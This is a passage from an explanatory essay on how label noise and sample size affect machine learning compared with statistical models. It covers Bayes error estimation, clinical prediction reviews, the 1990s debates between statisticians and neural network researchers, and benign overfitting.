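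*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, which Ishida also worked on, analyses this bias. With m labellers, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m when every case is clearly more likely to belong to one class than the other, but only in proportion to 1/√m in the worst case. For CIFAR-10, with about 50 labellers per image, the earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points, which is useless because the Bayes error for two classes can't exceed 50%. The new limit is 0.28 points, but it is also uninformative here. Its calculation assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, and since the estimate can't be negative, it can't be more than 0.05 points too low.

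The same paper proposes a correction for labellers who are systematically too unsure. It keeps their ranking of the images from least to most likely to belong to a class, but replaces the share of labellers who chose that class with a probability that fits the original labels. Suppose a third of labellers say "animal" for certain blurred pictures, but almost none of these are animals according to the original labels. The method then replaces one third with a number near zero. It works if the ranking is right, and it gave much more plausible estimates for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

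To test such methods without knowing the true Bayes error, researchers can add noise themselves. If they replace a share ρ of the labels with coin tosses, the Bayes error R* becomes

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R*

With ρ = 0.2, a Bayes error of 1% rises to 10.8%, and a good estimator should reflect the increase. The ranking method was among the best on most data sets in this test, but its guarantee holds only for two-class problems.

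With many classes and few labellers, estimates of the Bayes error can be very uncertain. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied texts labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 labellers per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. Across all the estimates he tried, the unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share above 100% is impossible. He also tried correcting for careless labelling, but the correction lowered the estimated Bayes error under the simplest method and could raise it under the others. From the most cautious estimate, he concluded only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

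Disagreement between labellers isn't always noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that much of the disagreement came from the labellers' stable habits rather than from difficult sentences. If one labeller is consistently strict and another lenient, a model given each labeller's identity can predict part of what looks like chance.

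These studies also show that machine learning now takes on much noisier problems than recognizing tables and chairs. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, about seven people judged each answer, and *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that they were unanimous for only 16.6% of the answers. Images can be noisy too, since even specialists disagree about some medical images. Ishida and colleagues estimated how often the best possible rule would be wrong about whether ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a paper, given its reviewers' scores. Their estimates were 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022. These figures measure how predictable the decisions were, not whether they were right, but they show more noise than there is in many machine learning test sets.

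### Neural networks in the clinic

Doctors began using neural networks in the 1990s to predict which patients would fall ill or relapse. The usual tool for this was logistic regression, which models the probability p of an event as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are measurements such as age or tumour size. A simple neural network generalises this formula. It computes several such weighted sums, bends each one into an S-shaped curve, and combines the results. With 19 measurements, logistic regression has 20 coefficients to estimate, while a network with five hidden units has 106.

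In 2000 the statisticians Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher published a critical review of neural networks in cancer diagnosis and prognosis. According to Cooper (2002), in *Knowledge Processing and Decision Support Systems*, they showed how these flexible models overfit, and criticised the way researchers evaluated them. One fault was testing a model on the patients used to fit it, the same practice Duda and Hart had complained about in 1973. The University of Freiburg's project page, *Artificial neural networks in oncology*, gives the group's conclusion that there was so far no evidence that the networks were real progress in the field. *Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches* (2001) also advised against replacing standard methods with neural networks for medical data, and reported some signs of publication bias.

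Cooper agreed with the criticisms but not with singling out neural networks. He doubted that medical researchers built and tested their logistic regressions any better. He wrote that neural network specialists already knew about these problems and avoided them, but that the clinical researchers who applied the methods lagged behind. If he was right, the machine learning researchers whom Friedman had found hard to convince in the early 1990s had learned to avoid them within a decade, while clinical researchers were applying their methods to noisy problems without the same precautions.

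Nearly twenty years later, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on a larger scale in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They found 71 medical studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that had used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict an outcome for individual patients. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors.

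They compared models by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also checked each comparison for five signs of unfairness, such as a faulty test procedure or different predictors for the two methods.

| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning in ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)) | 95% interval |
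|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75. Machine learning would on average reach about 0.81 in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. In the fair comparisons it would also get 0.75, with an interval from about 0.71 to 0.78, so its apparent advantage came entirely from the comparisons with a high risk of bias. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a debate between supporters of the two approaches, calls the better results under a high risk of bias a potential advantage of machine learning. This misreads "bias", which here means that the comparison was unfair, not that the data were difficult.

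The result fits Friedman's account, but it doesn't establish noise as the cause. Christodoulou and colleagues left out predictions from images, signals and data with very large numbers of measurements, the kinds of data on which machine learning has done best. Only three of the 26 studies with neural networks clearly used more than one hidden layer. The studies were also small for flexible methods, with a median of eight events per predictor, where an event is a patient in the rarer outcome group. Their AUCs ran from 0.52 to 0.99, so the outcomes ranged from almost unpredictable to almost perfectly predictable. If Friedman is right, machine learning should have gained more on the predictable ones, but an average over all of them can't show whether it did.

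Reviews of particular diseases have found the same weaknesses. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict whether stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models had a similar mean of 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. One would expect such a wide spread from flexible models fitted to small samples.

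Cooper's 2002 objection still holds for medical prediction models. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a review of models for a spinal cord disease, reports a highest AUC of 0.93 for machine learning, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for a logistic regression with three predictors. But the regression had been tested on patients from elsewhere, and none of the machine learning models had. One machine learning model used 1,032 image features, with about one event for every 12 features. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* finds poor methods and small samples in cancer research too, and notes that reviews of regression models report similar faults.

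### Large samples with weak signals

Breiman's table had no large, noisy data sets, but medical records now supply them. *Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* used nationwide clinical and insurance data to predict which patients would need the most expensive care. It compared logistic regression with several methods, including boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

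| Information used | AUC of logistic regression | AUC of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data only | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Age, gender and healthcare cost | 0.821 | 0.841 |
| Clinical data and healthcare cost | 0.824 | 0.844 |

With all the information, boosted trees had an AUC 0.020 higher than logistic regression. The improvement was small but statistically clear, so flexible methods can help with noisy outcomes when there is enough data. Adding the cost data to the clinical data raised the AUC of logistic regression by much more, 0.116.

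The table also shows that boosted trees with three inputs did better than logistic regression with all of them. Perhaps the risk doesn't rise with cost in the simple way assumed in the regression. If so, a statistician could have closed some of the gap by letting the effect of cost follow a curve.

Social scientists faced much weaker signals in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables from the first nine years and, for half of the families, six outcomes at age 15. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families and could use any method. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

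The best entries explained about 20% of the variance in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. The organisers' simple regressions, with only four predictors, did almost as well.

The low scores don't prove that the remaining variation was noise. With about 2,100 training families and six times as many variables, the teams could have missed a complicated pattern, and the survey may have left out what mattered most. But 160 teams using many different methods had failed to predict much better than a model with four variables. For a researcher with those data, it made little practical difference whether the unexplained part was random or had causes they couldn't detect.

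### Harrell's advice

In 2018 Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, used the signal-to-noise ratio as a guide to choosing between machine learning and statistical models. He recommended machine learning when the ratio is high, the sample is huge, and the inputs affect the outcome more in combination than individually. Printed letters, for example, have definite identities, and a machine can train on as many copies as it needs. He recommended statistical models when the outcome has a strong element of chance, the sample is modest, or researchers want to know the effect of a particular input and how uncertain it is. For example, one identical twin may get colon cancer while the other does not. In such cases, he argued, researchers should estimate probabilities rather than sort people into classes.

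This roughly generalizes Friedman's explanation. The mathematics in the last section supports part of it, since choosing among many rules generally takes far more data when none of them is nearly perfect. Much of the medical evidence also supports it.

Researchers seldom know the signal-to-noise ratio beforehand. Inoshita found that estimates from labellers can differ by 13 percentage points on the same texts, and labellers can't provide an estimate for future outcomes, such as whether a patient will relapse next year. The ratio also depends on the inputs. Predicting which patients would be expensive became much less noisy once the researchers knew the costs.

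Harrell's conditions also tend to occur together, so the successes and failures of machine learning rarely show which one was responsible. Digit data have low noise, large samples and inputs that matter only in combination, because a single pixel gives almost no information about which digit it belongs to. Clinical records often have high noise, small samples and predictors, such as age, that each have their own effect. But Breiman's breast cancer and ionosphere data showed large gains despite small samples, and the nationwide health data showed a modest gain despite a noisy outcome. On this evidence, noise limits how well any method can predict, and sample size affects how close a flexible method comes to that limit.

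A result from January 2025 weakens the condition about sample size. Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues published TabPFN, a neural network for tables of up to 10,000 rows. They trained it in advance on millions of artificial data sets, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch what relationships in a table usually look like. In their tests it predicted better on average than carefully tuned boosted trees, although neural networks had long done poorly on small tables. Those averages cover many kinds of data, so they don't show how much it gains when the outcome is mostly chance.

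## What did statisticians say about neural networks in the 1990s, and how were they answered?

Training a neural network is a form of statistical estimation, although many people who did it in the 1980s did not describe it that way. In *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, the econometrician Halbert White (1989) called the training procedures "inherently statistical techniques" and used statistical theory to examine their strengths and weaknesses.

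The most common procedure adjusts the weights w of a network f to make

Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))²

as small as possible over the training examples. Statisticians call this least squares, and Efron used it to fit his cholesterol curve. Among all functions of x, the one with the smallest expected squared error gives the average outcome for each x. If y is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0, that average is η(x), the probability of class 1. So the output of a trained network is an estimate of η(x), and another training set would have produced another estimate.

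### What network researchers already knew

Friedman told N. I. Fisher that at his first NIPS conference he found mostly electrical engineers and a lot of discussion of hardware. Some of the machine learning researchers he talked to in those days found it a little hard to grasp that the model that fits the data most closely does not always predict best.

Others knew it already. Researchers at Bell Labs wrote in the abstract of *Predictions and Generalization in Layered Networks* (1989) that it was "well known" that a small training error does not guarantee a small error on other data. At NIPS in 1991, John Moody presented *The Effective Number of Parameters*, which has a formula for the gap between the two:

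expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ²p/n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of training examples, and p is the effective number of parameters, which is smaller than the number of weights if the training procedure limits the weights. With σ² = 0.2, p = 20 and n = 100, the gap between training and test error is 0.08, so a network with a training error of 0.16 would have a test error of about 0.24. The gap is zero when there is no noise, which agrees with Friedman's concession about low-noise problems. But the formula is an approximation that requires enough examples to estimate the weights accurately.

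Overfitting was also a standard topic in the FAQ that Warren Sarle compiled for the internet newsgroup on neural networks. Even so, Bishop, a neural network researcher at Aston University, thought that many of the common mistakes people made with networks came from ignorance of statistical pattern recognition (Bishop, 1996). Friedman's memory is therefore believable for some researchers, but the theorists in the field were already working on the problem.

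### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat made the most detailed criticism in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They asked how a network's output for a single input would vary if researchers retrained it on many different samples.

Let g be the true average outcome at x. Let f be the prediction after training on one sample, and let f̄ be the average prediction over all samples of the same size. Then

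E[(f − g)²] = (f̄ − g)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the predictions are on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much they change from one training sample to another. The formula comes from writing f − g as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g), squaring it, and averaging over training samples. The cross term averages to zero because f − f̄ is zero on average and f̄ − g is the same for every sample. The error in predicting a new outcome also includes the variance of the outcome around g, which no method can remove.

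In the earlier example of two methods for estimating a probability, almost all of the first method's squared error came from bias, and all of the second's came from variance.

A network with one hidden unit can represent few patterns, so it is likely to have a large bias. Adding many hidden units lets it represent almost anything, including chance patterns in its training sample, so its variance may be large. Geman and colleagues called this a dilemma because, with a fixed amount of data, reducing either bias or variance usually increases the other.

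They tested the idea on points in a rectangle crossed by a wavy line. In the first version, points above the line always belonged to one class and points below it to the other. In the second, they moved each point in a random direction by up to one unit before deciding its class, which made the labels uncertain near the line. They trained on 100 samples of 100 points each and looked for the settings with the lowest squared error.

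| Labels | Best number of hidden units | Best number of nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 15 | 2 or 3 |
| Uncertain near the line | 1 | 8 or 9 |

This experiment directly supports Friedman, because only the noise differed between the two versions, while the rectangle, the line and the sample size stayed the same. When the labels had no noise, there was, as Geman and colleagues put it, "little need to control the variance". But the result also depends on the problem having only two inputs. In Friedman's own noiseless simulation, which had 20 inputs and the same number of training examples, a vote among 57 neighbours classified best.

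### Digits with flipped pixels

The second set of experiments is harder to reconcile with Friedman's account. Geman and colleagues used 1,200 digits that 12 people had written by hand for Isabelle Guyon at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The writers had followed a standard model for each digit, which made the problem rather easy. To make it harder, the researchers flipped each of the 256 black or white pixels in each image with a probability of 20%. A person could still identify most of the noisy digits, so the Bayes error was low.

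They set aside 600 digits for testing and drew training samples of 200 from the rest. A network with four hidden units did best after about 100 rounds of training. More training improved its fit to the training digits but made it worse on the test digits. The network overfit even though the labels had little noise. With 1,078 weights and only 200 examples, it could tell individual training digits apart by their flipped pixels.

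Even the best networks had a squared error of about 2, which by the researchers' rule of thumb means they misread about 40% of the digits. More hidden units lowered the bias and generally raised the variance. The true variance was probably larger than the measured variance, because two training samples shared about 67 digits on average and all the digits came from the same 12 writers.

Geman and colleagues then returned to the original, clean digits and changed how a nearest-neighbour classifier measured distance. Counting the pixels that differ gives a large distance between two identical sevens if one is slightly to the left of the other. They replaced this count with a measure of how much one image has to be stretched or bent to match the other, so that a shift adds nothing to the distance. The classifier improved significantly and did better than the neural network. They concluded that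 a good representation of the problem, which is a bias chosen by the researcher, matters more than the learning algorithm.

### A forecast about training data

From these results they made a forecast about an imagined machine that had to read every unambiguous handwritten character, whatever its size, position, lighting or writing material. They assumed that a human reader would always give the right label, so the best possible error was zero by definition. A general-purpose network would reach zero error with unlimited data, but they thought that a large enough training set "exists only in theory" and that the important properties therefore had to be built in.

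Their imaginary reader resembles Friedman's person who can always tell a chair from a table. Unlike Friedman, they concluded that sampling variation would make the machine fail even without noise.

Their forecast about data was too pessimistic, though the first successes relied on built-in structure. Geman and colleagues cited a 1989 network by Yann LeCun and others at AT&T that read ZIP codes. It had more than 64,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights, because it applied the same small feature detectors across the image. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained much larger networks of this type on more than a million photographs from ImageNet. The correct class was missing from the networks' top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best competition entry. The networks had learned the features they used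 to recognise dogs or cars, without anyone designing them by hand.

In 2020 researchers at Google tested the Vision Transformer, a network with much less built-in knowledge of images. When they trained it on ImageNet alone, it did worse than comparable networks of LeCun's type. When they first trained it on about 300 million images, it did as well or better. This fits the trade-off that Geman and colleagues described, in which a less biased method needs more data, but they underestimated how much data people would be able to collect and process.

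Their account of variance also needs correction. In the digit experiment, variance dipped in the largest networks, which had 24 hidden units. They suspected that stopping training early had affected this result, but later researchers found that error can fall again as networks grow very large, a pattern called double descent.

### The exchange of 1994

Two years later, *Neural Networks* (Cheng and Titterington, 1994) reviewed the subject for statisticians, and the journal *Statistical Science* printed comments from both fields. In *Comment*, Bienenstock and Geman wrote that success on new cases depends almost entirely on whether the training set is representative and whether the model happens to suit the problem. They thought handwritten digits were a special case because digits are simple shapes and researchers had very large collections of them, so a new digit would usually resemble one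 in the training set. They called this interpolation, meaning working out an answer from similar examples, not fitting every training example exactly.

As evidence, they pointed out that simple nearest-neighbour methods often did nearly as well as networks on such problems. Results from AT&T were consistent with this. On the ZIP code digits, an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate between 5% and 6%, only slightly higher than that of LeCun's network. In 1993 Patrice Simard, LeCun and John Denker reported an error rate of 2.6%, about as good as human readers, for a nearest-neighbour classifier whose distance measure ignored small shifts, rotations and changes of thickness.

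If Bienenstock and Geman were right, handwritten digits were easy to recognize partly because noise was low and partly because researchers had enough examples to cover the ways people write them. Nearest neighbours did badly on Highleyman's collection, which was far smaller.

They added that learning suitable representations of ordinary objects from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets". The ImageNet results contradict this if a million photographs is a realistic training set, though it probably wasn't in 1994.

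Andrew Barron, another of the commentators, had found a reason why networks might need less data than critics feared. Suppose a network has m hidden units, d inputs and n training examples. Barron's bound on its expected squared error, leaving out the noise and constant factors, is

C²/m + (md/n) log n

The first term is the approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is the estimation error, which grows with the number of weights. The number C measures how rapidly the true function varies. With the best choice of m, the total is about

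C √((d/n) log n)

For many older methods, the error falls much more slowly with n as the number of inputs increases. In Barron's bound, the rate stays close to 1/√n. Networks have this advantage because their hidden units adapt to the data. A method that adds up functions chosen in advance may, in the worst case, need about 2^(d/2) times as many functions to halve its squared error. With 20 inputs, that is 1,024 times as many, whereas a network needs only twice as many hidden units to halve Barron's bound on the approximation error.

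The theorem counters a claim by Geman and colleagues, who saw no reason to expect hidden units to do much better than other nonlinear devices. But the constant C in its bound can be enormous when there are many inputs, and the bound assumes that training finds the best weights, which it may not. The theorem proves that networks can avoid the difficulty for some functions, but it doesn't show that recognising faces or speech involves such a function.

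Breiman commented on the people who worked on neural networks. Talk of imitating the brain had put him off, but five years of going to neural network meetings had changed his mind. He described researchers who worked on speech and handwriting, often with 10,000 to 10 million examples, and used whatever method gave the lowest error. A statistician who analysed data would first be asked "what's your data model?", while a neural network researcher would be asked "what's your accuracy?"

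The sample sizes Breiman mentioned suggest another explanation for the neglect of sampling variation. An error rate of 5% measured on 10,000 independent cases has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, so omitting the standard error would seldom mislead anyone about the error rate, even if all the errors were due to noise. Breiman also noticed that there was little systematic research into when one method works better than another, and large samples do not excuse that gap.

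### Different networks from the same data

Brian Ripley, a statistician at Oxford, compared neural networks with other classifiers throughout the decade. Ripley (1994), in *Neural Networks and Related Methods for Classification*, treated networks as one of several kinds of flexible nonlinear regression, and observed that the methods statisticians had developed for the same purpose were much less widely known.

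Ripley was most concerned that slightly different starting weights can lead a network to quite different curves, even with the same data. Fitting a polynomial of a given degree to the same data by least squares always gives the same curve. In *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better?* (1997), he fitted a network with eight hidden units to 100 noisy points, using 25 sets of starting weights, and got many different curves that fitted about equally well. A standard error calculated from one of these curves was too small because it described how that solution would vary if the data changed a little, but did not account for the possibility of ending up at another solution.

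Ripley also tried several methods on fragments of glass from crime scenes, the source of the glass data in Breiman's table. He left out headlamp glass, then trained the methods on 89 fragments and tested them on 96.

| Method | Error rate | Error rate if both kinds of window glass count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 41% | 22% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26% | 17% |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 38% | 16% |
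| The same, averaged over fits | 38% | 14% |
| Network with 6 hidden units | 33% | 15% |
| The same, averaged over fits | 28% | 12% |
| Classification tree | 28% | 15% |

Ripley wrote that averaging had a "marked advantage" for networks that were complex enough. In the first column, it lowered the larger network's error from 33% to 28%, a difference of about five of the 96 fragments. Even if averaging corrected five mistakes and made no new ones, five changes that were equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way one time in 16. An error rate near 30% on 96 fragments also has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so the differences among the four best methods in that column could be due to chance. Ripley gave no standard errors, so statisticians too could omit them when reporting a classifier's accuracy.

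Averaging had a theoretical basis in Bayesian statistics, which neural network researchers had by then begun to use themselves. David MacKay published a Bayesian method for training networks in 1992, and Radford Neal developed another in his doctoral thesis under Hinton. Instead of choosing one set of weights, a Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, updates it using the training data D, and averages the predictions:

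P(class 1 | x, D) = ∫ P(class 1 | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible after training. One gives a patient a 95% chance of relapse and the other 45%. Ordinary training would settle on one of them, while the Bayesian answer is their average, 70%. If more data ruled out one set of weights, the answer would move towards the other set's prediction. The Bayesian answer therefore reflects the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample.

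Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a realistic network. MacKay approximated the distribution by a normal curve around a good set of weights, and used the same calculation to decide how strongly to penalize large weights. Neal used a computer to move through possible sets of weights, visiting plausible ones more often, and averaged their predictions. He also argued that, with suitable starting assumptions, there was no statistical reason to keep a network small just because data were scarce. Geman and colleagues had expected large networks to have high variance, but their argument was about networks that use a single set of weights.

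Ripley objected that Neal had not checked whether the computer had explored enough of the plausible weights. In Ripley's own experiments, simple versions of this method had great difficulty covering them all. His objection was about computation, and both sides agreed that a prediction should reflect uncertainty about the weights. MacKay and Neal are therefore strong counterexamples to the idea that neural network researchers treated whatever they found as real.

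### Breiman's case against data models

In 2001 Breiman used his contrast between the two questions to attack his own profession. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture, whose members assumed that a particular random process had produced the data and then estimated its parameters. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a method by its predictions.

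Breiman objected that a confidence interval or significance test describes the assumed model. If the model is a poor imitation of nature, the conclusions may be wrong however small the standard errors are. One of his examples was a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The analysts regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance, found that the coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman asked whether anyone could answer the question from these data at all, and whether inference made sense when the sample was the entire faculty.

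Leo Breiman thought that statisticians' usual checks on their models were weak. When he simulated data with seven inputs and increasing curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He recommended checking how well a model predicts cases not used to fit it. This is a good argument, because a test set can expose a bad model even when nobody knows which assumption has failed.

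Breiman's own examples show, however, that good predictions do not identify the right model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1% of the best. Each leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

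All 100 networks learned from the same data, so their differences were not due to sampling variation. His experiments with decision trees did involve it, since removing a random 2% or 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. A post office can ignore such differences when sorting mail, but a doctor who wants to know which symptoms matter would be falsely reassured by a stable error rate.

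### Cox and Efron reply

In a comment published with Breiman's article, the British statistician David Cox accepted that prediction without an explanatory model could be better in some cases, such as short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. But he added that people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data". Cox asked how many cancers the United States would avoid each year if doctors reduced their use of X-rays by 10%. A test set drawn from current patients can't provide the answer, because the reduction hasn't happened, so some understanding of how X-rays cause cancer is necessary.

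Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, agreed. He called it "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings" to assume that test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that scientists care about. To show what a careful data model can do, he described Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 disputed essays in *The Federalist*. They modelled how often each man used 165 selected words, then checked whether their conclusions depended on particular words or assumptions. The evidence favoured Madison for all 12. This was a classification problem, but nobody could look up the correct labels for the disputed essays, so Mosteller and Wallace had to use the model to judge how strong the evidence was.

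Cox defended confidence intervals and significance tests, but he noted that they show the uncertainty that would exist under idealised conditions, so they are often lower bounds on the real uncertainty. He suspected that weak data and poor study design limited conclusions more often than poor analysis did. This partly supports Breiman, whose salary study had a small p-value and doubtful data. But the standard error should still be reported, along with other sources of uncertainty.

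Efron replied that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. He discussed a study of hepatitis patients that Breiman had reanalysed to find the most important predictors. Efron and Gail Gong had earlier repeated the selection of variables on many artificial samples, each drawn at random from the original patients, a method called the bootstrap. No single variable was selected in more than 59% of the samples. Judging whether a variable is really important requires statistical inference, because an error rate doesn't measure this.

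He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put more effort into tuning the new method. Eighteen years later, Christodoulou and colleagues found much the same in medicine, where the advantage of machine learning disappeared when the comparisons were fair.

Another of Cox's points bears directly on Friedman's explanation. Breiman had praised support vector machines, which could separate the training examples in the ZIP code data perfectly once they used products of up to four pixels. Statisticians who used logistic regression had also seen perfect separation, but they distrusted it because with many variables it can easily happen by chance, and the boundary may then move a lot if the sample changes.

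A theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, which Breiman quoted, helps to tell the two situations apart. The support vectors are the training examples closest to the boundary, and they alone determine where it lies. If the classes can always be separated, the expected error on new cases is at most

(expected number of support vectors) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of training examples. The reason is that removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged, so a machine trained without that example would still classify it correctly. With 1,001 examples and an average of 50 support vectors, the expected error is at most 5%. If almost every example is a support vector, the bound is close to 100%, and the perfect fit gives no assurance at all. Cox's own view was that the matter was "ultimately" an empirical question in each application.

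## Why can a network that fits noisy labels exactly still predict well?

Large neural networks can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict fairly well. This seems to conflict with Friedman's advice to fit the training data as closely as possible when there is no noise, which suggests that doing so is wrong when the data are noisy.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, adapted the idea behind Fisher's randomisation test. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so the pictures held no information about the labels. They trained the same networks on the real and the random labels, with the same settings and without the usual methods for discouraging complicated fits.

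| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | Real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Inception, an image network, had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training picture, so it had room to memorise the labels. On ImageNet, a larger version fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

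The experiment rules out explanations that depend only on what a network can fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how closely the rules in a class can match random labels. For these networks it is near its maximum, and the resulting limit on the test error is too high to be useful. The VC dimension fails for the same reason. Uniform stability measures how much one training example can change the trained rule. It does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for the first two rows of the table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same limited conclusion that a useful guarantee also needs information about the data, the size of the trained weights or the training procedure.

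The results with real labels don't contradict Friedman. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so this was a low-noise problem, and Inception predicted well despite fitting the labels exactly. But the plain network also fitted the real labels exactly, and it still got almost half of the test pictures wrong.

Zhang and colleagues added noise by randomising only some of the labels, and the networks again fitted all of them. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90% when all were random. When only some were random, the networks still learned something from the correct labels despite memorising the wrong ones.

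### Double descent

According to a textbook that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote, a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". They tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Their program computed N random wave-shaped functions of each image, called features, and found weights for them by least squares. As they increased N, four things happened:

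1. With few features, training error and test error fell together.
2. As N approached 10,000, test error rose. Features that had little to do with the digits received large weights, because the program needed them to fit the last few examples.
3. At N = 10,000 there were just enough features to fit every example. The resulting rule was useless for classifying new digits.
4. Beyond 10,000, many different sets of weights fitted perfectly, and the program chose the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Test error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

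The second fall gives double descent its name, and Belkin and colleagues attribute it to the choice in step 4. Adding features widens the choice of perfect fits, so the smallest norm among them falls and the chosen curve gets smoother. When they fitted ten points on a line, the norm (adjusted for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

The peak appeared even though MNIST has almost no wrong labels. A few thousand random waves cannot represent the digits exactly, and the part they miss affects a least-squares fit as noise would. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data can therefore show this peak even when the labels contain little noise.

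Many successful networks had too few weights to get past the peak. With ten classes, a network needs about ten weights per example to fit exactly. In an experiment with 4,000 digits, Belkin and colleagues found the peak near 40,000 weights, which a network with one hidden layer reaches at about 50 hidden units. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many ImageNet networks had.

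### Where the noise goes

Linear regression shows how choosing the smallest norm can make noise harmless. Take a single training example with two inputs, 1 and 0.1, and an outcome of 1.01. The weights (1.01, 0) and (0, 10.1) both fit it exactly. Of all the exact fits, (1, 0.1) has the smallest norm, and it relies mostly on the larger input. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, finds this solution by itself in linear regression if all the weights start at zero.

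Now suppose there are n = 100 examples whose outcomes are pure noise with variance σ², and d useless inputs, which are independent normal variables with the same spread. The best prediction is always zero. The fitted rule's expected squared error exceeds the minimum by

dσ²/(n − d − 1) if d is below n − 1

nσ²/(d − n − 1) if d is above n + 1

| Useless inputs | Extra error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
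| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | No finite average |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

With 100 inputs there is only one exact fit, and it usually needs very large weights. With 10,000 inputs, the rule spreads the noise of each example over 10,000 tiny weights. Their contributions add up to exactly the noise for that example, but mostly cancel for a new case because its useless inputs have different values.

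A rule that predicts well must also keep the signal. If we add one useful input that is always +1 or −1, and shrink the 10,000 useless ones to a standard deviation of 0.01, the smallest exact fit gives the useful input about 99% of the weight it would get in a regression without the others. Error in estimating that weight adds about 0.01σ² to the squared error on new cases, and the memorised noise adds another 0.01σ². The rule therefore fits every outcome exactly, including the noise, while its squared error on new cases rises by only about 2%.

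If the useless inputs had been as large as the useful one, the rule would have given the useful input only about 1% of its correct weight. The noise would still have cancelled, but the rule would have lost nearly all of the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found general conditions for exact fitting to be harmless. They consider directions, meaning weighted combinations of the inputs, and how much the data vary along each. Three things must hold:

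- The data vary strongly in only a few directions compared with the number of examples.
- There are many more weak directions than examples, and the variation is spread fairly evenly over them. If it is uneven, there must be more of them still.
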